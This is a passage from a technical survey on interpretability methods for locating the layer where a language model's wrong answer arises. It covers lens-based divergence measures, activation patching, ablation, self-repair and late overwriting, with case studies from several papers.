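The two things compared need not be prompts. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, combines the early layers of a base model B or its fine-tuned descendant D with the late layers of either. If Y(early, late) is the final margin of such a combination, Zhou's measure is

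C = [Y(D, D) − Y(D, B)] − [Y(B, D) − Y(B, B)].

A positive C means the descendant's late layers contribute more to the descendant's token when they follow its own early layers. C doesn't identify a layer, because the experimenter chooses where to split the model.

### Comparing the two predictions

Other summaries compare the whole prediction in the clean run with the whole prediction in the changed run. The simplest is the *first divergence layer*, which Han and colleagues use:

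first divergence layer = the smallest k at which the top tokens of the two readings differ.

If the six-layer model's vocabulary contained only the right token and the wrong one, the first divergence layer would be 5 for both errors. With a real vocabulary, two runs may first differ on a filler token.

Readings can also diverge many layers before the model loses the right answer. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, classification prompts in which the labels of the worked examples override the meaning of the text. Readings for these prompts and for control prompts differed significantly starting at layer 3. At layers 9 to 11, the lens still gave the right label almost 100 per cent of the time for both, and by layer 14 it no longer did so for the failing prompts. The paper compared groups of prompts rather than the top tokens of one pair, but a first divergence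 layer can mislead in the same way.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports that two formats of a question diverge at layer 25 of 32, and asks whether this layer causes the failure or is only where it becomes visible.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) measures how far apart the two distributions are. If p is the clean reading, q the changed one and m their average, then

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

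The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the readings agree, never exceeds 1 bit, and stays the same if the two runs are swapped. But it has no sign, so it can't show whether a change raises or lowers the right token's probability. It also counts probability that moves between tokens unrelated to the error. Han and colleagues' version may have a further problem, because their formula, as printed, applies the unembedding without the final normalisation. Vectors tend to get longer with depth, and longer vectors give more extreme probabilities, so the same disagreement can produce a larger JSD at a later layer.

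To summarise how the JSD develops, Han and colleagues introduced the *Cascading Amplification Index* (CAI). If f is the first divergence layer and L the last layer, then

CAI = (number of steps from f to L at which the JSD grows) / (L − f).

They interpret values near 1 as persistent amplification and values near 0 as self-correction. But the index ignores the size of each step. In the two-token version of the example, the JSD between layers 5 and 6 rises from 0.28 to 0.51 bits in A and from 0.25 to 0.31 bits in B. Both errors get a CAI of 1, although the increase in A is about four times as large. Nine tiny increases followed by a drop to almost zero would give 0.9, even though the model had nearly corrected itself. The index is also coarse when the runs diverge late, and it is undefined if they first diverge at the last layer.

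### Comparing the vectors

We can also skip the lens and compare the vectors themselves. If a and b are the clean and changed vectors at a layer, their *cosine divergence* is

1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

This is Labiosa and colleagues' sensitivity measure. They summarise the resulting curve by its slope and by the share of the initial divergence that has disappeared by the last layer, neither of which identifies a particular layer. For example, if the divergence falls from 0.10 to 0.04, the share is 60 per cent.

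The layer with the largest cosine distance needn't be where the predictions differ most. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared words such as "bank" in two contexts, using GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. In the Qwen model, the median cosine distance was 0.38 in early layers, 0.63 in middle layers and 0.42 in late ones, while the KL divergence between the two predictions kept growing from early to late layers. The other two models showed the same pattern. The differing predictions were not errors, but a search for errors that relied on cosine distance would also tend to pick the middle layers.

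Cosine divergence also ignores the lengths of the vectors. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) changed either the direction or the length of a vector, moving it the same distance in each case. By the last layer, the change in direction had grown 24.8-fold and the change in length 7.8-fold. The change in length, which cosine divergence leaves out, grew less but was not negligible.

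The plain distance between the vectors includes length, but picking the layer where it is greatest creates a worse problem, because this will tend to select a late layer whatever the error. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), the mean distance rose from 0.17 at layer 0 to 6.70 at layer 27, and the paper includes a caveat that its distances are not normalised by layer.

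Labiosa and colleagues average over positions, which can hide a local change. In a 200-token prompt, changing the vector at one position moves the average by only 1/200 as much. But comparing position by position is difficult when an edit to the prompt alters the tokenisation. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) points out that, after a spelling change, differences between layers may partly reflect mismatched positions.

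### Which position, and which part of the word?

All these measures depend on where in the text we read. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) subtracted Phi-2's vectors for "The currency of Japan is" from those for "The capital of Japan is" and applied the unembedding to the difference. In the late layers, the difference at "Japan" gave words about places on one side and words about money on the other, while at "is" it gave the names of capitals and currencies. When the final answer is wrong, we need to read at "is", though the cause of the error may lie at "Japan".

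The token at the reading position should also be the same in both prompts. Tuomi compared a sentence about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture. When both ended in "dull", the difference between novel and lecture was readable as early as layer 4. When one ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", the difference became readable only at layers 30 to 32, so using a synonym moved the apparent location by more than 20 layers.

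When a word spans several tokens, the analyst must also decide which token's reading to use. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) uses the first content token of a longer answer. *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) gives a word the rank of its worst-ranked token at each layer, so the word counts as settled only when all its tokens have settled. This rule can never place the settling layer earlier than a rule that follows only the first token, and it may place it much later. For a substitution error, the natural place to measure the margin is the first token at which the right and wrong words differ.

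### Which rival?

The margin also needs a wrong token. We can use the one that the model finally wrote and keep it fixed, as in the table. Mann and colleagues instead subtract the highest logit among all the other tokens at each layer:

margin against the strongest rival = logit of the right token − highest logit of any other token.

This margin is positive only when the right token ranks first. The rival can change from layer to layer, so the margin may jump even when the gap between the two words we are comparing stays the same. With a fixed rival, the right token may lead by 2 logits while a third token outranks both. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, the first token of the right answer, "9.8", had a probability of 0.3 per cent at layer 25 in the failing format, and the leading token was "both". A margin between two numbers would not have shown that "both" was leading. *Sparse Readout Prism*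 (2026) compares the top logit with both the runner-up and the average over the vocabulary. The second comparison shows whether a token stands out in general, but not whether it beats a particular competitor.

Choosing a separate rival token for each prompt can invalidate a comparison between prompts. Zhou trained models to produce the same answers from either ordinary instructions or made-up codes, and at first took each prompt's rival from the model's predictions for that prompt. The two rivals matched in only 2 of 468 pairs. Zhou then used the same rival for both prompts, taken from a reference prompt with neither kind of instruction.

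### Averaging over prompts

Suppose ten errors each lose 4 logits at a single layer, and that layer is different for each error. The averaged curve loses 0.4 logits at each of the ten layers, so the loss looks spread out even though each error's loss occurred at one layer.

The opposite mistake is to assign one layer to a model when the layer varies from prompt to prompt. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with four options. For each model, they chose the layer at which the average rank of its eventual answer improved most. This rule always returns a layer, however gradual the change. On 100 questions from the QASC dataset, the average rank in Qwen3-4B went from 2.31 to 1.04 at layer 25 of 36, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the eventual answer already ranked first on nearly all the questions. In Llama-3.1-8B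 it went from 2.35 to 1.42 at layer 18 of 32, with a standard deviation of 0.62, which implies that another option still ranked first on roughly a third of the questions. On a harder dataset, the same rule gave layer 23 for Llama. The method also tracks only the exact option labels, and Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal note that a middle layer might favour "b" or "second" instead of "B".

Successes and failures should have separate curves, because a single average could describe neither group. When a prompt forbids a word, *Semantic Gravity Wells* finds that the word's probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls if the model obeys, but keeps rising if it fails. Reporting the spread over prompts also helps. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, all six confidence intervals for the average differences at the last layer include zero, although the averages alone look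 like small effects.

### Relative depth

Layer 25 is near the end of a 28-layer model but less than halfway through a 64-layer one. Researchers therefore compare models by *relative depth*, the layer number divided by the number of layers, though they calculate it in slightly different ways. Agarwal and colleagues number the layers from 0 and divide by the number of layers minus one, so the last layer is at 1. Scott and colleagues count 12 layers in GPT-2 Small, while Rathi counts 13, presumably including the initial embedding. These differences have little effect in a deep model, but in GPT-2 they can move a result by several percentage points.

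Relative depth doesn't show how many layers are involved. The last quarter of Mistral-Small-24B is 10 layers, and the last quarter of Llama-3.3-70B is 20, so two errors "in the last quarter" may be located with very different precision. Comparing models by relative depth also assumes that the stages of the computation scale with the number of layers. If the last two layers of every model did the same job, that job would take up a sixth of GPT-2 Small and a thirty-second of Qwen2.5-32B, and a plot of relative depth would show a difference between the models that didn't exist.

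Rescaling does not make the readings equally reliable either. Rathi excludes layers 1 to 9 of Qwen3-0.6B from the summary statistics because their readings are unreliable, but keeps all of GPT-2's layers because excluding that many would leave only four.

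## How can one test that a layer causes the wrong word?

If the margin collapses at layer 20, the error becomes visible there, but an earlier layer may have caused it. To test for a cause, we have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes. Researchers either copy in a state from another run or damage part of the model.

### Activation patching step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe *activation patching* as three runs of one model. In the Eiffel Tower example, the experimenter first runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and records the output, and finally runs it on the Colosseum prompt again with one saved state copied in. The experimenter repeats the third run for every layer or component of interest.

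Activation patching can only reveal parts of the model that behave differently on the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds the parts that deal with the language. Likewise, comparing two versions of a problem that differ only in whether they say "$5" or "5 dollars" can locate the effect of the format, but not the arithmetic that both versions need.

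Every saved state belongs to a token position, so the prompts should have the same number of tokens, with corresponding tokens in the same places. Matching the number of words is not enough, because one word can take several tokens. Lincroft and colleagues mention that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four. If the changed word has one token more than the original, every later token moves by one position, and a patch that matches states by position number puts one token's state where another's belongs.

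The experimenter must also choose what to copy. The residual stream after layer 12 contains everything that layers 1 to 12 wrote at that position, so a patch there may succeed because of what layer 3 wrote. Copying the residual stream at every position after layer 12 always produces the clean output, because layer 13 then receives exactly what it received in the clean run, so this test gives no evidence about the layer. Copying one position, or only the output of one attention or MLP sublayer, gives more specific evidence. For instance, we would expect a patch at the word "Colosseum" to succeed in early layers and fail once later positions have received the relevant information from that word.

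### Measuring recovery

Zhang and Nanda measure the effect of a patch as a share of the lost margin:

recovery = (patched margin − changed margin) / (clean margin − changed margin).

Suppose the clean margin is 2.8 and the changed margin is −1.6, so the change lowered the margin by 4.4 logits. A patch that raises the margin to 1.7 recovers 3.3 of those logits, or 75 per cent. A patch that raises it to −0.5 recovers 25 per cent, and the model still writes the wrong word. The right word scores higher than the wrong one once recovery passes 36 per cent.

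Some studies instead count how many wrong answers a patch corrects. This count can miss partial effects. If four layers each restore a quarter of the margin in this example, none of them corrects the answer alone, and the count is zero for each. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer the margin for exploratory work.

A patch that damages the model so badly that it scores both words equally brings the margin to 0, which still counts as a 36 per cent recovery here. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two words' scores separately. The formula becomes unstable when the clean and changed margins are close together, a case that the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) excludes. With margins of 0.1 and −0.1, a meaningless disturbance of 0.2 logits can count as full recovery. Recovery can also exceed 100 per cent, as it did for some prompts with misleading labels in *In-Context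 Fixation*.

How the experimenter corrupts the prompt can affect where the error seems to be. Instead of replacing a word, some researchers add random noise to its vector. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, patching five neighbouring MLP sublayers at a time. With noise, the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16, and the peak was two to five times as high as with word replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend replacing words.

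### Ceiling, floor and the check at the input

A recovery rate should be compared with a ceiling and a floor. The identity patch, which copies every layer at once, gives the ceiling, and a patch with random values gives the floor. Labiosa and colleagues used both on Qwen2.5-14B. The identity patch corrected 85.0 per cent of the failures and the random patch 20.5 per cent. Single-layer patches averaged 73.1 per cent in the first third of the model, 71.1 per cent in the middle third and 42.3 per cent in the last. Rescaled so that the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 100, these averages become 82, 78 and 34. Only the figure for the late layers falls, because the random patch corrected nearly half as many failures as they did. Some of the failures were probably so narrow that almost any disturbance could reverse them.

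Three of the five models in Labiosa and colleagues' main comparison fell below their 80 per cent threshold for the identity patch, so a failed single-layer patch shows little in those models. A simpler check in *Semantic Gravity Wells* is to run the patching code without replacing anything and confirm that the output is identical.

The most useful check is to patch at the input. Suppose a clean prompt and a changed prompt have the same length and differ only in the fifth token. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only in the vector at position 5. Copying the clean vector into the changed run at that position makes it identical to the clean run, so recovery must be complete. After the first layer, attention may have carried some of the difference to later positions, so a patch at position 5 may recover less.

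If patching the changed positions close to the input recovers almost nothing, the code may be copying the wrong positions or writing to the wrong place. A recovery curve that stays near zero at every layer is not evidence of a distributed error until the procedure has passed this check.

The check applies only to patches of the residual stream that cover all the changed positions. If both prompts end in the same token, patching the input at the last position should recover nothing. Patching the output of the first attention sublayer doesn't guarantee full recovery either, because the changed word's vector stays in the residual stream. The check may be impossible if the prompts have different lengths. It's also uninformative when the clean run comes from another version of the model, such as the unquantised original, because both runs then start from the same prompt.

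### Sufficient and necessary

*Ablation* means removing part of a model's computation to see how the model's behavior changes. The experimenter can set that part's output to zero, its average over many texts, or its value on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer the last option, because zero has no special meaning inside a model and may push it into unusual states.

Copying a clean state into the changed run tests whether that state is *sufficient* to restore the right word. Copying a changed state into the clean run tests whether the clean state was *necessary* to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda show with two imaginary circuits that these tests can disagree:

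| How the answer depends on parts A and B | Restore A alone in the changed run | Spoil A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | Still wrong | Becomes wrong |
| Either is enough | Becomes right | Stays right |

In the first circuit, restoring A and B together would correct the answer, but restoring one part at a time finds neither. In the second circuit, spoiling one part at a time finds neither A nor B.

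*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives an exact version of the disagreement between patching and ablation for a simplified model in which contributions add up. Patching a part shifts the margin by the difference between its contributions in the two runs, while ablating it removes its whole contribution to one run. Suppose two parts each contribute 3 logits in the clean run and −1 in the changed run, and nothing else contributes. The margins are then 6 and −2. Patching either part into the changed run gives a margin of 3 − 1 = 2, which corrects the answer and makes that part look decisive. Deleting either part leaves a margin of 3 in the clean run and −1 in the changed run, so neither answer changes and the part looks dispensable.

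Real components also affect one another. Khemais tested the simplified model on small transformers trained on a synthetic task and found that its predictions got worse as these interactions grew (rank correlation −0.83 across 39 ablations). Even without interactions, a successful patch doesn't prove that a part is the only cause, and a part may still matter when its patch fails.

### Is 9.11 bigger than 9.8?

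In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11. The model answered correctly when the prompt was only the question followed by "Answer:". It answered wrongly when the question was between "Q:" and "A:", and it nearly always answered wrongly in the official chat format. The lens readings for the working format and the Q&A format diverge at layer 25 of 32, and Sandoval used patching to test whether the failure comes from that layer.

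Copying whole layers from the working format into the failing one was inconclusive because patches at layers 23, 25 and 27 produced gibberish such as "://://". Sandoval concludes that the two formats use incompatible representations, but misaligned positions could also explain the gibberish. The opening "Q:" moves the question to later positions, yet the procedure matched states by position number, up to the length of the shorter prompt. Copying this way before the first layer would produce a mixture of the two prompts instead of the working one, so this experiment has no valid input check.

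On this prompt, copying the attention sublayer alone fixed the error only at layer 10, 15 layers before the visible split. The model then gave the right answer in every trial. At layers 6 to 9 the error remained or the answer was ambiguous, and at layers 11 to 28 the error remained. Copying layer 10's MLP output had no effect. When Sandoval copied layer 10's attention in the other direction, the working format began to produce the error.

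Sandoval also tested whether another difference between the formats affected the error. Format tokens made up 75.6 per cent of layer 10's attention output in failing prompts and 59.4 per cent in working ones, but varying that share between 40 and 60 per cent had no effect on the error.

The more detailed claims are much less secure. Sandoval reports that any eight of layer 10's sixteen even-numbered heads are enough for the repair, that seven are too few, and that odd-numbered heads never work. But elsewhere in the paper the repair needs all 32 heads, and in a figure caption single even-numbered heads succeed. Testing every subset of the even and the odd heads 50 times, as the paper describes, would take about 6.5 million runs, but the paper gives a total running time of four to five hours, with one prompt processed at a time. Sandoval also describes copying sometimes the attention sublayer's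 output and sometimes its attention weights, which are different interventions.

There is also little evidence that the result generalises. The model always chose its top token, so 1,000 trials of the same prompt amount to one observation. Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers. The Q&A format produced the error for two of them, and the repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but not for 10.9 and 10.11. The text nevertheless gives a success rate of 80 per cent. Sandoval measured how often several other models make the mistake, but patched only this one. The study illustrates why a split in the readings needs a causal test, but it gives little reason to look for other errors at layer 10.

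### Damaging one layer at a time

We can also run the test in reverse, by damaging a chosen layer and recording which errors appear. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, did this to Vicuna-13B, the 40-layer language part of a model that also accepts images. They replaced selected weights w in one layer with

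w′ = w × (1 + ε),

where ε is a random number with mean 0. By varying the layer, the share of the layer they modified and the spread of ε, they defined 7,200 versions of the model. The models then took two tests designed for people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. One test asks for the names of pictures and the other for the last word of a sentence or a short answer.

The researchers sorted the wrong answers the way clinicians do. "Goat" for a picture of a sheep is a semantic error, and "sheeb" is an error of sound. With light damage, most answers remained correct. When they modified 30 to 50 per cent of a layer, semantic errors and unrelated words became the main failures. With heavier damage, the model increasingly gave no answer. Semantic errors were most common when the damage was in roughly layers 8 to 20, which lie 20 to 50 per cent of the way through the model.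 Damage to layers 1 to 5 had less effect. Errors of sound were much rarer than in patients, perhaps because the model works with tokens rather than assembling words from sounds.

"Goat" for "sheep" is the kind of mistake this report concerns, so the peak suggests that middle layers matter for choosing between related words. It doesn't show that an undamaged model's semantic errors begin there, because damage at layer 12 changes the input to every later layer, and the wrong choice may happen in one of those. The peak may also depend on the amount of damage. If damaging a layer stops the model from producing words, it will cause few semantic errors, however much that layer contributes to word choice.

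The study's main aim was to compare a damaged model with stroke patients. The researchers predicted a brain injury from the model's errors and compared it with the injuries of patients who made similar errors. The prediction matched these patients' injuries better than those of randomly chosen patients in 67 per cent of conditions for picture naming and 68 per cent for sentence completion. This comparison doesn't test the finding about middle layers, which comes from a single model. Two of the researchers have ownership interests in companies with patents on the method.

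### When the rest of the model compensates

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant because later components compensate for its absence, an effect called *self-repair*. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which later components made up for about 70 per cent of what the ablated component had contributed.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to …", where the right word is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". *Retrieval heads* look back at "Mary" and raise its score. *Copy-suppression heads* lower the score of the name the model is about to predict, so they normally work against "Mary". After removing retrieval heads, Gupta and colleagues split the effect on the margin into

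H = D − R − B − N.

D is the removed heads' direct contribution, and H is the loss that reaches the output. R is the repair from copy-suppression heads subtracting less, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP sublayers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the repair totalled 0.97 logits, of which R accounted for 0.32 and B for 0.51.

The amount of repair varied with model size. In six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data, Gupta and colleagues removed retrieval heads that contributed about 0.8 logits. They then repeated the removal while holding the copy-suppression heads and selected backup heads at their clean values, so that these heads could not respond. The losses below are in logits.

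| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with the responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the average margin improved slightly after the removal. Someone running an ordinary ablation study would have concluded that these heads do not help the model choose "Mary". In the 12B model, about two thirds of the loss reached the output. Ablation results from a small and a large model can therefore differ even if the removed heads contributed equally, because the rest of the network compensates differently.

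Part of the reason is that the small models have more suppression to remove. On intact runs, copy-suppression heads lowered the margin by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model. However, the blocked losses don't follow a smooth trend, and at 2.8B the loss is twice the direct contribution. Holding a head at its clean value also affects later layers, so the last column doesn't measure only what the removed heads did.

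Gupta and colleagues found a similar overall trend when they quantised the retrieval heads to 4 bits instead of removing them. In the 410M model, 55% of the direct loss reached the output, compared with 91% in the 12B model. A small quantised model may therefore write the right word despite substantial internal damage. All of these results come from one task with templated sentences, and the quantisation was simulated.

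It is less clear whether self-repair involves parts that switch on only when another fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a backup head in GPT-2 Small whose direct contribution to the right name rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the primary heads are gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a single removal can't distinguish a switch from a steady response to the strength of the incoming signal. They therefore changed the signal by degrees in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. A value of λ = 1 leaves the signal as it was, 0 puts it halfway between the true and false versions of the statement, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite version. For 68 of the 81 later components they could test, the contribution E to the right answer followed a straight line,

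E = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants fitted for each component (strictly, "own" takes one value for true statements and another for false ones). Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at two others fairly well. A negative γ means that the component's contribution rises as the signal weakens, without anything switching on. If we treat removal as λ = 0, the backup head's two values fit such a line with own = 0.21 and γ = −0.14, though two points fit any line. Ahmad and colleagues chose their components because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may be different elsewhere.

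Compensation also occurs in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer added, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two contributions. If the contributions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The researchers did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or Phi. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Deleting a layer in the five families with this pattern therefore also removes some of the next layer's correction, so the output can change less than the deleted layer's contribution suggests.

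## Why does a model form the right word and then write another?

In some errors, a lens shows the right token leading in the middle layers and a wrong one leading at the end, a pattern called *late overwriting*. Later layers sometimes do the opposite and correct a wrong middle reading. To show that late overwriting caused an error, a study needs a reading in which the right token really leads and an intervention on the later layers that restores its lead. Several studies that describe their errors as late overwriting have only one of the two, and in some of their cases the right word never led.

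### Copying a label from the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave eleven models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, followed by a new text to label. The labels were correct in one version of the prompt, but in another the researchers rotated them, so that every positive review, for instance, was marked "negative".

Lens readings in the early layers were about equally accurate whether the prompt contained correct or false examples. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Averaged over 14 datasets, GPT-J's accuracy with false examples was 47.7 per cent at layer 16 and 37.4 per cent at the output. The later layers clearly lowered accuracy, but more than half of the readings at layer 16 were already wrong. The accuracy measure also corrects for a model's general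 preference for certain labels, so a reading can count as correct even if the right label doesn't rank first.

Halawi and colleagues obtained the figure for layer 16 by switching off all the later layers. That is exactly what the logit lens does, so it isn't a separate causal test, but switching off only some of the later parts is. GPT-J's accuracy with false examples was 47.6 per cent without the late attention sublayers and 38.0 per cent without the late MLPs, so the late attention caused nearly all the loss in accuracy. In GPT-NeoX-20B, however, removing the late attention didn't help (accuracy was 44.4 per cent, against 45.2 for the intact model).

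The researchers then looked for *false induction heads*, attention heads that look back at the labels of earlier examples of the same class and raise the scores of those labels. They picked the five heads in GPT-J whose attention best fitted this pattern on a toy dataset. These heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's, compared with an average of −0.04 for random sets of five heads. Removing them closed 38.9 per cent of the accuracy gap between right and false examples, while removing five random heads barely helped. This is good evidence that copying causes part of the error, though more than half of the gap remained.

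The model may simply be following the prompt, which consistently uses "negative" to mean positive. To test this, Halawi and colleagues replaced the two labels in a dataset of film reviews with "A" and "B". The middle layers had done better than chance with the original words but did no better than chance with the letters, so they respond to what the labels mean. It may still be reasonable for the late layers to adopt the prompt's usage, and whether the result counts as an error depends on which token is chosen as the reference.

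*In-Context Fixation* uses a more extreme prompt, in which all eight examples carry the label "cat" and the text to classify describes a dog ("barks, fetches sticks"). Six base models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, preferred "dog" to "cat" in at most 12 per cent of cases, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the labels were balanced. One corrective example just before the question raised accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent, but the same example at the start of the list had no effect.

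The paper argues that models choose from the set of labels in the prompt instead of copying a single one. When the labels were a mix of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", four models together gave the five words 42 to 67 per cent of the probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2 per cent. Heads that copy several labels at once could produce the same result, so I don't think this rules out copying.

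The lens readings look like late overwriting, but a bias in the lens could also produce the high scores at the earlier layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, as noted earlier, the lens still gives the right label ("dog") nearly 100 per cent of the time at layers 9 to 11, and never by layer 14. Prompts with balanced labels also score near 100 per cent at layers 9 to 11, although only 49 per cent of their final answers were right. All the test items described dogs, so a lens that favours "dog" over "cat" at these layers, whatever the text is about, would score 100 per cent on both kinds of prompt even if the model hadn't recognised the dog. The paper argues that any bias cancels because both kinds of prompt go through the same lens. That is true of the difference between their scores, but the claim that the model had the right answer depends on the scores themselves. Running the lens on descriptions of cats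 would help settle this, because a lens with this bias would read those as "dog" too.

Patching provides causal evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. In Pythia-1B, replacing the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 at the last token with those from a prompt that had the same question and balanced labels raised the average probability of "dog" from 4.8 to 43.1 per cent. The average on the balanced prompt was 44.3 per cent, and the paper reports a recovery of 98.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 84 to 112). Patched alone, layer 7 recovered 47.8 per cent, layer 10 25.9 per cent and layer 11 42.4 per cent. This set ranked second of all 560 possible sets of three layers, and the average set recovered only 18 per cent. Even with full recovery, the model would often be wrong, since Pythia-1B is right only 56 per cent of the time on balanced prompts.

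Four of Pythia-1B's 128 attention heads, in layers 7, 8 and 10, together recovered 87.6 per cent. But setting heads to zero did not reduce the error, and it made the model worse on balanced prompts. The paper concludes that the heads are sufficient but not necessary, probably because of self-repair. The two tests may not have used the same heads, because the paper describes the zeroed heads in one place as these four and in another as heads selected by their direct effect on the logits.

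In Llama-3.2-1B, patching the best single layer recovered only 6.7 per cent, while patching five layers together (7, 9, 10, 14 and 15) recovered 89.2 per cent, so the error is spread across several layers. Patching all 16 layers recovered everything, which shows that the procedure works. Three of the five layers come before the lens reading collapses, so the prompt already has an influence at layers where the lens still shows the right label.

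### A stock answer

Models can make similar-looking errors when counting, even if the prompt contains no false label to copy. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five instruction-tuned models a list with the word "apple" repeated ten times and asked how many times it appears. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 answered correctly.

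Venkatesh checked which number ranked highest before and after each sublayer. In all three failing models, an MLP in a late layer wrote the final wrong number: layer 14 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, layer 26 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. These layers are 85 to 93 per cent of the way through the models.

The model seems to give a stock wrong number for lists of repeated words. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for every list of 8 to 15 apples. It also answered 8 for ten repetitions of "cat" or "the", but correctly answered 10 when the repeated item was the digit 0 or 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words restored the right answer. The MLP in layer 26 shifted the scores by 1.75 logits towards the wrong number when the words were separated only by spaces, and by 2.1 to 4.1 logits the other way with any of the other separators.

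It is less clear that this MLP overwrites the *right* number. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top-ranked number just before layer 14's MLP was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples. For ten apples, 10 was among the top five at layers 14 to 16 but never ranked first, so the MLP replaced one wrong number with another. When Venkatesh set the MLP's output to zero, the model still answered 8 for ten apples, and its answer for 12 and 15 apples changed to 16.

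Llama-3.2-3B fits the description better. For a list of ten apples, 14 led at layers 22 and 23, 10 led at layers 24 and 25, and the MLP in layer 26 then put 14 back in the lead. However, 10 also led just before this MLP for lists of 11 and 12 apples, so the leading number tracked the list's length only roughly. Setting the MLP's output to zero moved the margin 2.25 logits towards 10, but the model still answered 14. Replacing the output with its average over other prompts changed the answer to 11. Those prompts were lists of ten *different* words, for which this model also answers 11, so the average itself may have pushed the model towards 11. This method can't settle the question for Qwen2.5-1.5B, because its tokeniser splits "10" into two tokens.

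Venkatesh argues that the models had the right count all along, because a linear probe could recover it. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe explained more than 99 per cent of the variance (R²) from the first layer onwards. But the probe's 13 prompts differed only in how many times they repeated the word, so prompt length always grew with the count. The probe may have measured length, which a model could represent without counting the repetitions.

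### A count in a direction the output does not read

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) avoids this problem by varying passage length separately from the count. The main experiments tested Qwen3-8B on questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. A probe recovered the count with an R² of up to 0.997, while probes trained on shuffled counts averaged −0.04.

Garcia proposes that the model stores the count in a direction that the unembedding barely uses. The average cosine between the probe's direction and the unembedding rows for numbers was 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions. With a cosine this close to zero, changing the count in the vector has little direct effect on the numbers' logits.

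If this is right, the correct number never takes the lead, so the error isn't late overwriting. The lens readings are consistent with this. At the last token, the share of cases in which the correct number led the other numbers peaked at 41.6 per cent at layer 26 and fell only slightly, to 38.6 per cent, by the end. On prompts that the model got wrong, the correct number led at an average of 2.4 of the 36 layers, compared with the 1.8 expected from picking at random among the 20 numbers compared.

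Garcia tried two main repairs. One retrains only the nine unembedding rows for the digits 1 to 9. The other leaves the unembedding unchanged and adds small trainable adapters to the parts of attention that help determine which positions it draws information from and what information it moves. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Change to Qwen3-8B | Choosing among nine digits | Writing freely |
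|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 7.2 |
| Nine retrained unembedding rows | 60.7 | 0.0 |
| Attention adapters | 96.0 | 83.1 |

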